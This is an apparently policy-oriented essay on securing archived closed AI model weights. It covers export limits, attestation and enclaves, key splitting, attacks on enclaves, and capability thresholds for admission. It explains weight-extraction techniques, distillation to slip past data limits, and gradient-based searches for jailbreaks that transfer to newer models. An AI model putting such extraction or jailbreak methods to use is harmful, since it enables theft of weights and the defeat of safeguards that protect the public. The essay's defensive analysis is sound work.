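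Changing a model's internals has been rated the riskiest kind of access overall. An archive might reasonably worry more about researchers reading them, which could let someone steal the weights, because it can replace an altered working copy from the original but can't undo a theft. Changing internals is still a serious risk if a researcher removes a model's safety training inside the environment and then asks it for help with an attack. The archive would need to monitor what researchers ask such a model, as well as what they take away.

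To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend blocking exports from the research environment, using hardware enclaves, reviewing session logs, and screening the people who get access. Contracts should require evaluators to destroy data they no longer need. To protect credentials, they recommend using security keys, granting the narrowest possible permissions, and assessing each evaluator's security before access begins. Accounts should expire automatically, and somebody should check for dormant ones.

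An archive can easily neglect to assess the evaluator's security, because it may think only of defending its own building. Hurel and colleagues give the example of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at the software firm Salesforce. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen Drift's access tokens and used them to copy large volumes of those records. Someone who stole a researcher's login could enter an archive in the same way, though the sandbox and output checks would still apply.

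### What an interface can reveal

A model's outputs contain information about its weights, so some weights can be exposed even when the weight files are out of reach. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered a layer of weights from commercial models by sending ordinary queries.

The attack uses the last step of a language model's calculation. The model has a list of *h* activations and multiplies it by a matrix *W*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each possible next token:

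scores = *W* × activations

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the scores depend on only *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width, perhaps a few thousand. If an attacker collects the list of scores for each of more than *h* different prompts, at most *h* of the lists can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. Counting the independent lists reveals *h*. Standard linear algebra then gives *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

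The companies' interfaces showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues got other tokens to appear by using a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more likely. For less than $20, they extracted the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

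The attack recovered one layer of each model, which is far from enough to run it. But a research environment that returns activations reveals much more than a commercial interface. If a layer multiplies 8,192 activations by a square matrix of weights, and a researcher can see the inputs and outputs, 8,192 independent examples are enough to calculate the matrix, apart from small rounding errors. One document of about 6,000 words could supply them. The researcher's code could repeat this for other layers without opening a weight file.

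An archive could refuse to return some activations, but an experiment may need them. The size of the weights a thief calculates from activations protects the archive better, because the thief still has to get them out of the building. A single matrix of 67 million weights would fill 134 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

### A daily limit on outgoing data

An archive can limit the total amount of data that leaves each day. At 100 megabytes a day, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years. That limit is a tenth of the one-gigabyte limit in the earlier example based on RAND's measures.

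A thief could shorten the wait. If the model uses two bytes per weight, rounding the weights to half a byte would cut the files to 500 gigabytes and the time to under 14 years, though the model would lose some quality. If the archive allowed 100 megabytes a day per account, a thief who controlled 20 accounts could copy out the rounded model in 250 days. The limit should therefore apply to the whole environment. Twenty projects would then have an average of 5 megabytes a day each, which is still 150 times the size of the probe.

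The limit has to cover every route out of the environment. It does not stop an administrator from removing a drive, and the software that enforces it is only as secure as the machine it runs on.

It also offers little protection against thefts that don't require the full weights. A researcher could use the old model's answers to train a much smaller one inside the environment. A model with 7 billion weights at half a byte each is only 3.5 gigabytes, which the researcher could export in 35 days. Or the researcher could export the answers as text, at more than 10 million words a day, and train the smaller model elsewhere. Reviewers would have to notice that a project was exporting far more text than its experiment needed.

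The most damaging secrets may be smaller still. A description of the model's architecture fits on a page, and a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may be one paragraph long. No practical data limit would stop text that short from leaving the environment. Kembery and colleagues warn that malicious users might use unsecured "legacy models" to jailbreak newer ones. A researcher with access to an old model's gradients could search efficiently for such prompts and then try them on its successor. An archive could withhold gradients from projects that don't need them and require researchers to report any jailbreaks to the developer before publishing.

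How much the limit hinders honest researchers depends on the experiment. Ten thousand answers of 500 words each come to about 30 megabytes, so most benchmark runs would fit within a day's limit if no other project needed it. Activations are much larger. Recording all 80 layers of the model in the probe experiment takes 1.3 megabytes per token, so 100 megabytes would hold only 76 tokens, roughly a short paragraph.

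Researchers can avoid most of this problem by analysing the activations inside the environment. But some analyses produce large results, such as a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people may be able to interpret. One with 131,072 features for a single layer would have about 2.1 billion weights and fill 4.3 gigabytes. Exporting it would use up the archive's whole allowance for 43 days. The archive could store it for other researchers to use on site, or allow a larger export after a closer review.

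### How UK Biobank made the change

Medical researchers have already been through a similar change. UK Biobank, which has health and genetic data from half a million British volunteers, used to let approved researchers download data to their own institutions. In 2021 it opened the Research Analysis Platform, an online system where they can work on the data remotely, and it later made this the normal way to use the data. The genetic files had become too large for many institutions to download and store, and remote work gave UK Biobank more control over what happened to participants' data.

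Its experience is encouraging for archives because it shows that a large research community can adapt to working this way. But the change came after years of downloads, and a new platform can't retrieve files already on other institutions' computers. An archive of closed models could avoid this problem by starting with remote access.

A limit on how much data can leave a research environment should protect weights better than it protects medical records. A few kilobytes may hold a patient's whole record, which can harm that patient if it leaks, but a few kilobytes of a model's weights are useless to almost everyone. An environment that can't prevent small leaks might therefore be unsuitable for health data but acceptable for weights, provided that its staff check separately for jailbreaks and trade secrets.

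### What developers already show outside evaluators

Developers already give some outside evaluators more access than they give customers. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the access included the models' raw reasoning.

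Government testers have also had non-public access to some of the developers' safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of the classifiers that screen requests and answers, along with details such as known vulnerabilities and the scores the classifiers produced.

Charnock and colleagues write that developers often restrict evaluators to black-box access and limited information, and that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week would be very short for an archive's users, who may have to resubmit their code several times before it works.

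These cases show that leading developers will let selected outsiders test models and safeguards that the public can't examine. They are weaker evidence that developers would do the same for a large number of academics. A developer can get to know a few evaluation teams, whereas an archive might have to vet a new team every week. But the archive wouldn't need to trust its researchers as much if they only submitted code from outside the building.

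Output checks, in which someone inspects results before they leave the environment, could let a developer hold back a finding that embarrasses it. METR states in its report on the pilot that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge the conclusions, but redactions could still remove details that another scientist needs to repeat the work. An archive could have its own staff check results against published rules that cover only security, set a deadline for each decision, and let researchers appeal to someone independent of the developer.

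### When nationality decides who may use a model

A remote environment gives a government a single place to cut off many users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

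Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same.

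The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that when Mythos 5 returned, access at first went only to selected American organisations with federal approval.

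The difference matters to an archive because researchers often need a model without its filters. A filter that blocks some questions would change the results of a rerun, and an AL3 experiment may bypass filters. If a government treated unfiltered access as it treated Mythos 5, an archive might be able to serve only approved American institutions. However, the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, including the very capable Claude Opus 4.8, and most of an archive's models would be older than Opus 4.8.

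An archive could comply with a nationality rule more easily than Anthropic could, since it would know its users and could check their passports when they applied. But the rule would still split many research groups, which often include foreign students and colleagues abroad. Greenberg Traurig warns that indirect use can also count as an export, for example if a company's internal software passes a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. So an American professor couldn't safely get around the rule by submitting a foreign student's code under the professor's own name.

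The archive's location and staff would matter too. If an order with the same wording were applied to a model in a British library, it would shut out nearly everyone who worked there. A developer could avoid this by keeping the environment in the United States, but foreign researchers' access would then depend on American policy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the June order showed allied countries how they could lose a frontier model overnight. It predicts that such restrictions will push other countries towards open-weight models and models of their own.

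An archive can't prevent a government from issuing such an order, but it can limit the damage to research. It could tell applicants in advance which models carry nationality rules, and save the code and intermediate results of any project it has to suspend. If the order ends after a few weeks, as it did in June, the researchers could continue where they stopped. If it lasts longer, the archive could offer to have an eligible colleague repeat the experiment independently, if the law allowed it to share the results.

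## Encrypted storage and confidential computing

Whoever runs a remote research environment can normally read the weights, so a bribed administrator is still a risk. Encryption can make the files useless to the organisation that stores them. It works very well for a sealed copy but is harder to use for a model that has to run, because no practical method yet lets a processor compute with weights that stay encrypted throughout.

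### A sealed copy and its key

Encryption at rest means keeping a file scrambled while it is in storage. The usual method, AES-256, uses the same random 256-bit key to scramble and restore the file.

A thief who steals only the encrypted weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 gets 1.4 terabytes of data that looks random. The file's size roughly indicates how many weights the model has, and its name or date might identify the model. A machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years to try half the possible keys, so the thief would do better to look for the key.

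An archive that encrypts weights has to store the key separately from them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a common arrangement in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts, or "wraps", the first. The wrapped key can be stored beside the weights as long as the wrapping key is kept elsewhere. To change the wrapping key, the archive re-encrypts a 32-byte key instead of terabytes of weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it acceptable for the storage of encrypted weights to be less secure than the environment where a machine decrypts them, but they warn that an insecure backup can undo the protection. Encrypting the archive's copy also does not protect an unencrypted copy left on the developer's servers.

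If one person holds the key, an attacker has only one person to bribe, and one accident can make the model unreadable. Secret sharing, which can split a whole model among several libraries, can also split a key, and each share is then only about 32 bytes long. Suppose the developer wants any three of five trustees to be able to rebuild the key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, a computer treats the key as a number *s*, picks two random numbers *a* and *b*, and forms the curve

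f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The five trustees receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three trustees can work out *s*. For example, if *s* is 7, *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the first three trustees hold 12, 21 and 34. They recover the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two trustees learn nothing, because for every possible key there is one curve that passes through both their points. (The real method uses very large numbers and does the arithmetic on remainders after division by a prime.)

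The illustrative risks used earlier for the three libraries give each share a 2% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen each year. At those rates, the chance that thieves collect three of the five shares in one year is about 0.001%, and the chance that accidents destroy three is about 0.008%. If nobody checks or renews the shares for twenty years, the chances rise to 4.5% for theft and 21% for loss. Renewing all five shares every year keeps the twenty-year chances at about 0.02% and 0.16%. A thief with three shares would still need the file. These figures hold only if the risks are independent, so the trustees should not all use the same building or password manager.

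A divided key can also enforce the terms of an escrow. If the agreement allows access only after the developer goes bankrupt, three of the five trustees have to agree that this has happened before anyone can read the weights. The developer might include a university, a law firm and a public agency among the trustees, since they are less likely to collude than five employees of one library.

The scheme is weakest when the trustees meet to rebuild the key, because whoever controls the computer they use could copy the key. The archive can re-encrypt the weights under a new key afterwards, but this doesn't protect copies stolen before the change. An archive should therefore report the theft of an encrypted file to the developer, even though the thief can't read the file yet.

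### Which parts future code-breaking threatens

An archive's encryption has to last for decades. On 2 December 2026, the US agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

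Neither the companies nor the government said which methods were weak, but the available clues point to public-key cryptography, which uses one key to lock a message and a different key to open it. The NSA's guidance, quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), tells organisations to record the algorithms they use for key establishment, signatures and certificates, which are all public-key tasks. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Valsorda infers from the algorithms the guidance singles out that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. These curves protect much of the web's traffic.

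That inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Garrett points out that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each family, so an algorithm's absence from its list doesn't mean the algorithm is insecure. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of these curves, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They often call a method broken if any attack beats its intended strength, even an attack that nobody could carry out in practice.

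An archive's parts are not equally exposed:

| Part of the archive | Usual method | What better code-breaking could do |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted weights | AES-256 | A quantum computer could in theory cut the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far out of reach |
| The divided key | Secret sharing | Nothing, because too few shares contain no information about the key |
| A key wrapped with, or sent using, a public key | RSA or elliptic curves | Open a copy that somebody recorded years earlier |
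| Signatures on files and hardware reports | RSA or elliptic curves | Forge them |

The algorithms named in the passage Garrett quotes are all public-key ones. This is mildly reassuring about AES-256, but it isn't proof, since the AI companies' findings remain secret.

The wrapped key is the main concern. If an archive wraps the key using an elliptic curve and stores it beside the weights, a thief could copy both and wait until the wrapping can be broken. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Better wrapping in 2035 would not protect a copy stolen in 2028. This matters most for models that will still be dangerous when the wrapping can be broken.

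A sealed archive can avoid the threat that quantum computers pose to public-key cryptography by not using it to protect its secrets. The developer encrypts the weights with AES-256, delivers them on a drive and hands each trustee a share of the key in person, so an eavesdropper has no network traffic to record. This would be sensible for early deposits because Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods until the first half of 2027.

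An archive that runs models needs to send keys over a network, so it should use the new post-quantum standards from the start. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. That makes it a poor choice for an archive meant to last decades. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

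AI has also discovered an attack on the type of mathematics behind two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that using the attack against the standards themselves would take a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. But the panel expects the attack to improve. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can, combine methods based on different mathematics, and build systems whose methods are easy to replace. An archive can follow this advice with little overhead because it needs to wrap only a 32-byte key. If it combines methods, a thief would have to defeat all of them.

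Forged signatures threaten the integrity of the collection. Someone in 2040 might alter a stored model and forge its developer's signature, but the hash that the developer published when the model was deposited would still expose the change.

### How a host can run a model it cannot read

A model's weights must be in readable form while it runs, so an administrator of an ordinary server can copy them from memory. A trusted execution environment, or hardware enclave, is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted so that the machine's owner can't read them. RAND recommends this approach, called confidential computing, for its top two security levels.

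Suppose a university archive owns the server and the encrypted files, while the developer keeps the decryption key. When the archive starts an enclave, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave puts in memory. No software on the server can read this temporary key, so an administrator who looks at the memory sees only encrypted data. The processor destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops.

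The developer then has to know what program is running in the enclave, since a malicious one could send the weights out. Attestation lets the developer check this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the low-level startup code to the program that runs the model. The processor signs a report containing these hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature comes from a genuine chip.

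The developer sends a fresh random number for the report to include, so that the archive can't replay an old report. The developer then compares the hashes in the report with those of the program it approved. Every party can check the program if its source code is open and its build is reproducible, meaning that anybody who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. Without open code and a reproducible build, the developer would know that some fixed program was running but not what it did.

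If the report is correct, the developer's key service releases the model's key, encrypted with a temporary public key that the enclave put in the report, so only that enclave can decrypt it. The enclave then decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes this kind of arrangement for companies that host other companies' models, in which the host can run the service but can't read the model or the users' requests.

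Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes Nvidia's H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. The main processor handles unencrypted weights before passing them to the GPU, so it also needs an enclave. The two enclaves encrypt the data that passes between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe attaching an ordinary GPU to a protected processor, but they say this is not fully secure because the data crosses the link unencrypted.

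Where the key service runs affects who could steal the weights. A cloud company's service is convenient, but an attacker who took over the developer's cloud account could change the rules and release the key. A service on the developer's own machines avoids this risk but is difficult to build securely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the service offline until somebody needs the model. That would suit an archive well, because the developer could connect the service for a scheduled experiment, log the release and then disconnect it. If the developer later closed, trustees with shares of the key could take over this role.

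NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design does not protect against flaws in the program that runs the model, a compromised administrator of the key service, or side channels (clues, such as timing, that leak from a running machine). The host can also switch the server off. A model inside an enclave still answers questions, so the archive has to review outgoing results, as in any remote research environment.

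*Confidential Inference Systems* covers running a model but not fine-tuning it or doing interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside. To offer these, an archive would need to approve a much wider range of programs, each of which might leak weights from the enclave, by accident or by design.

### The cost in speed

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from confidential computing at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's 2023 account of the H100. Phala, a company that builds confidential computing services, tested Nvidia's chips in 2024 and measured a slowdown of under 7% for most typical language-model queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the CPU and the GPU, and the GPU's own calculations were hardly affected. Both companies have a commercial interest in low figures, but even a 7% slowdown would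 add only 42 minutes to a ten-hour experiment.

These figures may not apply to the largest models. Kimi K3's weights would fill at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the chips would constantly exchange data. *Confidential Inference Systems* does not cover the security of the connections between chips. A 2024 enclave pilot also identified the timing of messages between GPUs as a possible leak that needed research. An archive could begin with early models that fit on one chip. Theft of these models would also usually do the least harm.

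Attestation can also show researchers that they are using the right model. The zero-knowledge proofs that South and colleagues tested do this without special hardware, but they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Attestation is faster but requires researchers to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Two pilots and the first commercial uses

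The 2024 pilot tested whether two organisations could work together through an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, set up the pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The pilot ran on an H100 and a protected AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud, using GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests.

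Each organisation first published a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used these to write the evaluation code. Both organisations then read and approved all the code, checked the enclave's attestation and sent in their real files. Neither could see the other's files, and only the researcher who had started the job received the results. The researcher could still see the model's full architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2, but a developer might regard a recent model's architecture as a trade secret.

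The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same live call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Trask and colleagues concluded that the human procedure needed more work than the computing. In an archive, a researcher who has to correct a program five times would need five approvals, and a developer has little reason to keep engineers on call for its retired models. The archive could reduce the burden by having the developer approve a standard set of experiments in advance.

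The pilot demonstrated the procedure but protected nothing secret. OpenMined's software was later used in a test with real secrets. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see their questions. One set of questions, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another set about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined calls these the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

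The technical paper by Trask and colleagues acknowledges the shortcuts. Google could not rewrite all of its software with open components in time, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not reproduce some of the operating system's builds. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intended.

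The Gemini pilot's more important limitation for archives is that the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so Google did not have to trust an outside host with its weights. A developer using an archive would be sending its weights to a machine that somebody else owned. The pilot is therefore good evidence that an enclave can keep weights from visiting researchers, but much weaker evidence that it can keep them from the host.

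Other organisations are adopting the technology. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial service, Model Vault Encrypted, that aims to hide customers' questions and answers from everyone involved in running it, including Cohere. Cohere's stated goal is to protect users' data, whereas an archive mainly needs to protect the weights. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards.

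### Attacks by someone who has the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks showing that enclaves can fail against somebody with physical access to the server. A team from KU Leuven and the universities of Birmingham and Durham published Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap and, with another partner, TEE.fail. All three attacks require a device fitted between the processor and its memory, as well as control of the server's ordinary software. Between them, the teams tested three enclave technologies, Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

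| Attack | Type of memory | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | The protected memory of Intel SGX; on AMD SEV-SNP, a way to pass off altered software as genuine |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key with which Intel SGX signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX, and secret keys inside AMD SEV-SNP |

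TEE.fail showed that servers using DDR5, the newer type of memory, are vulnerable to such cheap attacks too. The attack also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs, which depends on the CPU's enclave.

Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA also states that its design does not cover physical attacks. This position is reasonable when a large cloud company runs the hardware in a guarded building, because outsiders can't easily reach the servers and a technician would have trouble finding the one that held a particular customer's data.

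An archive offers much less of this protection against its own staff. The machine is in the archive's building for years, staff may know exactly which server runs the models, and nobody from the developer is there to watch. In a small archive, the same employee may replace faulty memory and administer the software, which would give that person both kinds of access that the attacks need. The equipment for the attacks costs less than a laptop.

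A stolen attestation key could do more damage than reading the contents of one enclave. The thief could use it to sign a false report that an ordinary, unprotected computer is a secure enclave. If the developer's key service accepted reports from any genuine chip, it would then give the thief the key to decrypt the whole model. The developer can limit this risk by accepting reports only from chips it has registered and inspected. An attestation key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless, although an insider could still attack a registered server.

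The discoveries of December 2026 might let an attacker forge an attestation report without physical access. Intel's enclaves sign these reports using P-256, the curve that Schneier's source said was broken. Remote forgery might become possible if the source is right and the attack becomes affordable. Replacing the signature method could be difficult where it is built into the hardware. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA tells organisations to identify equipment they cannot patch and decide what to deal with first. An archive should expect to replace its enclave servers several times in the life of its collection.

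Enclaves are still worth using in an archive that runs models. They can stop remote intruders and remote administrators from copying the weights directly out of memory. The developer can then concentrate on the few people with physical access to the server. It could require a locked cage that the archive's staff can't open alone, and inspect the hardware before releasing the key for each session. It could also put the server in a data centre that neither side owns, while the archive handles applications and results. These measures cost money and slow down repairs, and researchers have to wait for each inspection before they can start work.

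Confidential computing may not be enough for the most dangerous models. *Confidential Inference Systems* notes that RAND's top two levels call for enclaves that resist physical attacks, which the processors in these tests did not. Until manufacturers sell enclaves that can, a developer that needs this level of protection has a strong reason to deposit only a sealed copy. It then matters much less that the archive has the drive, because the drive holds no key and nothing on it runs. The trustees would not rebuild the key for researchers until better hardware was available or the model had become less dangerous.

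## Archiving only models below a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability above which a model gets stricter protection or stays out of the archive. A developer that seals a dangerous model until it becomes less dangerous can use a threshold to tell when that has happened, and an archive can use one to decide whether to accept a model. A threshold limits the harm a successful theft could do, whereas vaults, sandboxes and encryption make theft less likely.

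### Absolute and relative rules

Under an absolute rule, an archive accepts a model only if tests place it below a fixed level for every danger the archive tracks, such as help with biological weapons. Under a relative rule, it accepts a model once open-weight models match it on every tracked danger. The relative rule is based on the assumption that nobody gains much by stealing a model when anyone can download others with the same dangerous abilities.

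Suppose an archive tracks two dangers and tests every model with its safeguards removed. The invented scores below are the share of test tasks each model completes.

| Danger | Retired model | Best open-weight model | Archive's fixed limit | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 62% | 80% | 50% | Fail | Pass |
| Cyber offence | 48% | 35% | 55% | Pass | Fail |

The archive would reject this model under either rule, but for different reasons. Its biology score is over the absolute rule's limit, so that rule excludes it unless the archive raises the limit, even though a thief could do better with the free model. The relative rule excludes it because it is more capable in cyber offence than any model that can be downloaded, although its score there is under the absolute limit. If an open-weight model scores 50% in cyber offence a year later, the archive can accept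 the retired model under the relative rule.

Averaging the scores would give the wrong answer. The open-weight model averages 57.5% and the retired one 55%, but a thief who wanted to break into computers would still prefer the retired one. Toh and Jain's scheme for graded access to AI avoids this problem by putting a system in the highest tier that any single measure indicates.

Chance also affects test scores. On a test of 100 tasks, it could move a score of 48% by about ten percentage points either way, so an archive should require a clear margin before it treats a model as matched.

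Critics can object that a relative rule lets in very dangerous models as long as equally dangerous ones are already public. Anthropic's safety policy uses a similar relative argument, called "marginal risk analysis". If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in its governance, must both approve the risk report. An archive could likewise require a second approval for any model that passes only the relative rule.

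### Where developers draw the line

The leading developers already tie security to capability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Like Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require stronger security and tighter controls on use for a model that crosses a threshold. Toh and Jain point out that these frameworks set out what the developer must do but cover little about who else may have the model.

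Anthropic's capability thresholds used to place stricter limits on the company. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Under the May 2025 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was below the thresholds or had the stricter protections known as ASL-3.

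In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry but can't promise to do alone. Three of the thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 edition bear on the theft of weights:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
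| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious research into security, and central logs of AI development | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |

SL4 is only a recommendation, so an archive can't assume that Anthropic secures its own copy of such a model to that level. A fourth threshold covers sabotage by AI systems. None of the four covers cyberattacks, so an archive that copied the list would miss one of the main dangers of recent models.

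Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get these stricter protections, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not needed. An archive that refused every model given these protections would accept Sonnet 3.7 but refuse Opus 4 and more capable successors such as Opus 4.5.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic has applied the protections as a precaution when it was unsure. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. Stronger models are also available by the time such trials finish.

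A strict absolute rule would exclude a harmless model if its capabilities were uncertain. A relative rule seems easier to apply, since the archive only has to give the retired model and a comparison model the same test. But if both models get nearly everything right, the test can't show which is more dangerous, and the archive might accept the retired model too readily.

An archive with several depositors would also need its own capability threshold. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish, so one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body assign models to tiers, because developers' own assignments lack outside verification. For older models that nobody has tested for dangers, the amount of computing used in training gives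 a rough first indication of capability. Toh and Jain would use it only to raise a model's tier, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

### Publishing a model on a schedule

One proposal would have the developer commit to the relative rule in advance. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which includes the results of its safety tests. Outsiders can't confirm that the tested model is the one they are using, or that the company has published complete transcripts.

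Under the proposal, the developer would include a hash of the weights in the model's public identifier, so that the identifier changed whenever the weights did. The developer would run the system-card tests inside a trusted execution environment, with a complete record and an attestation. It would then place the deployed model in escrow with a schedule for publishing it, for example once public models are at least as capable on every tracked risk. After publication, anyone could check the hash and rerun the tests.

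A developer that expected its retired model's weights to be published eventually would have less reason to exaggerate its safety results. But an archive that accepts a model too early can still seal it or send it back, whereas nobody can recall published weights, so public models should be further ahead of the retired model before publication than before deposit. The schedule could combine this condition with an earliest date, since public models might not have caught up by the date alone. Somebody other than the developer would have to judge whether the condition had been met, because a developer with an embarrassing model would have a reason to deny it. Until publication, the escrow would hold an extra copy that thieves could try to steal.

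xAI's release of Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 shows that a developer of closed models is sometimes willing to give up the secrecy of its old weights, and researchers no longer need the company's servers to study those two models. It is weaker evidence that a developer would accept a binding schedule, because xAI chose the dates itself. And unless a developer publishes a hash while a model is in service, researchers have to take its word that the released files are the ones its customers used.

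### How quickly public models catch up

A relative rule is useful to researchers only if open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones, and so far they have. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. In cyber offence, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those it tested in 2026.

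The size of the gap depends on the test. In AISI's short tasks, which measure single skills, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In the longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in cyber offence, but that its overall abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. An archive's choice of test could therefore change a model's admission date by several months.

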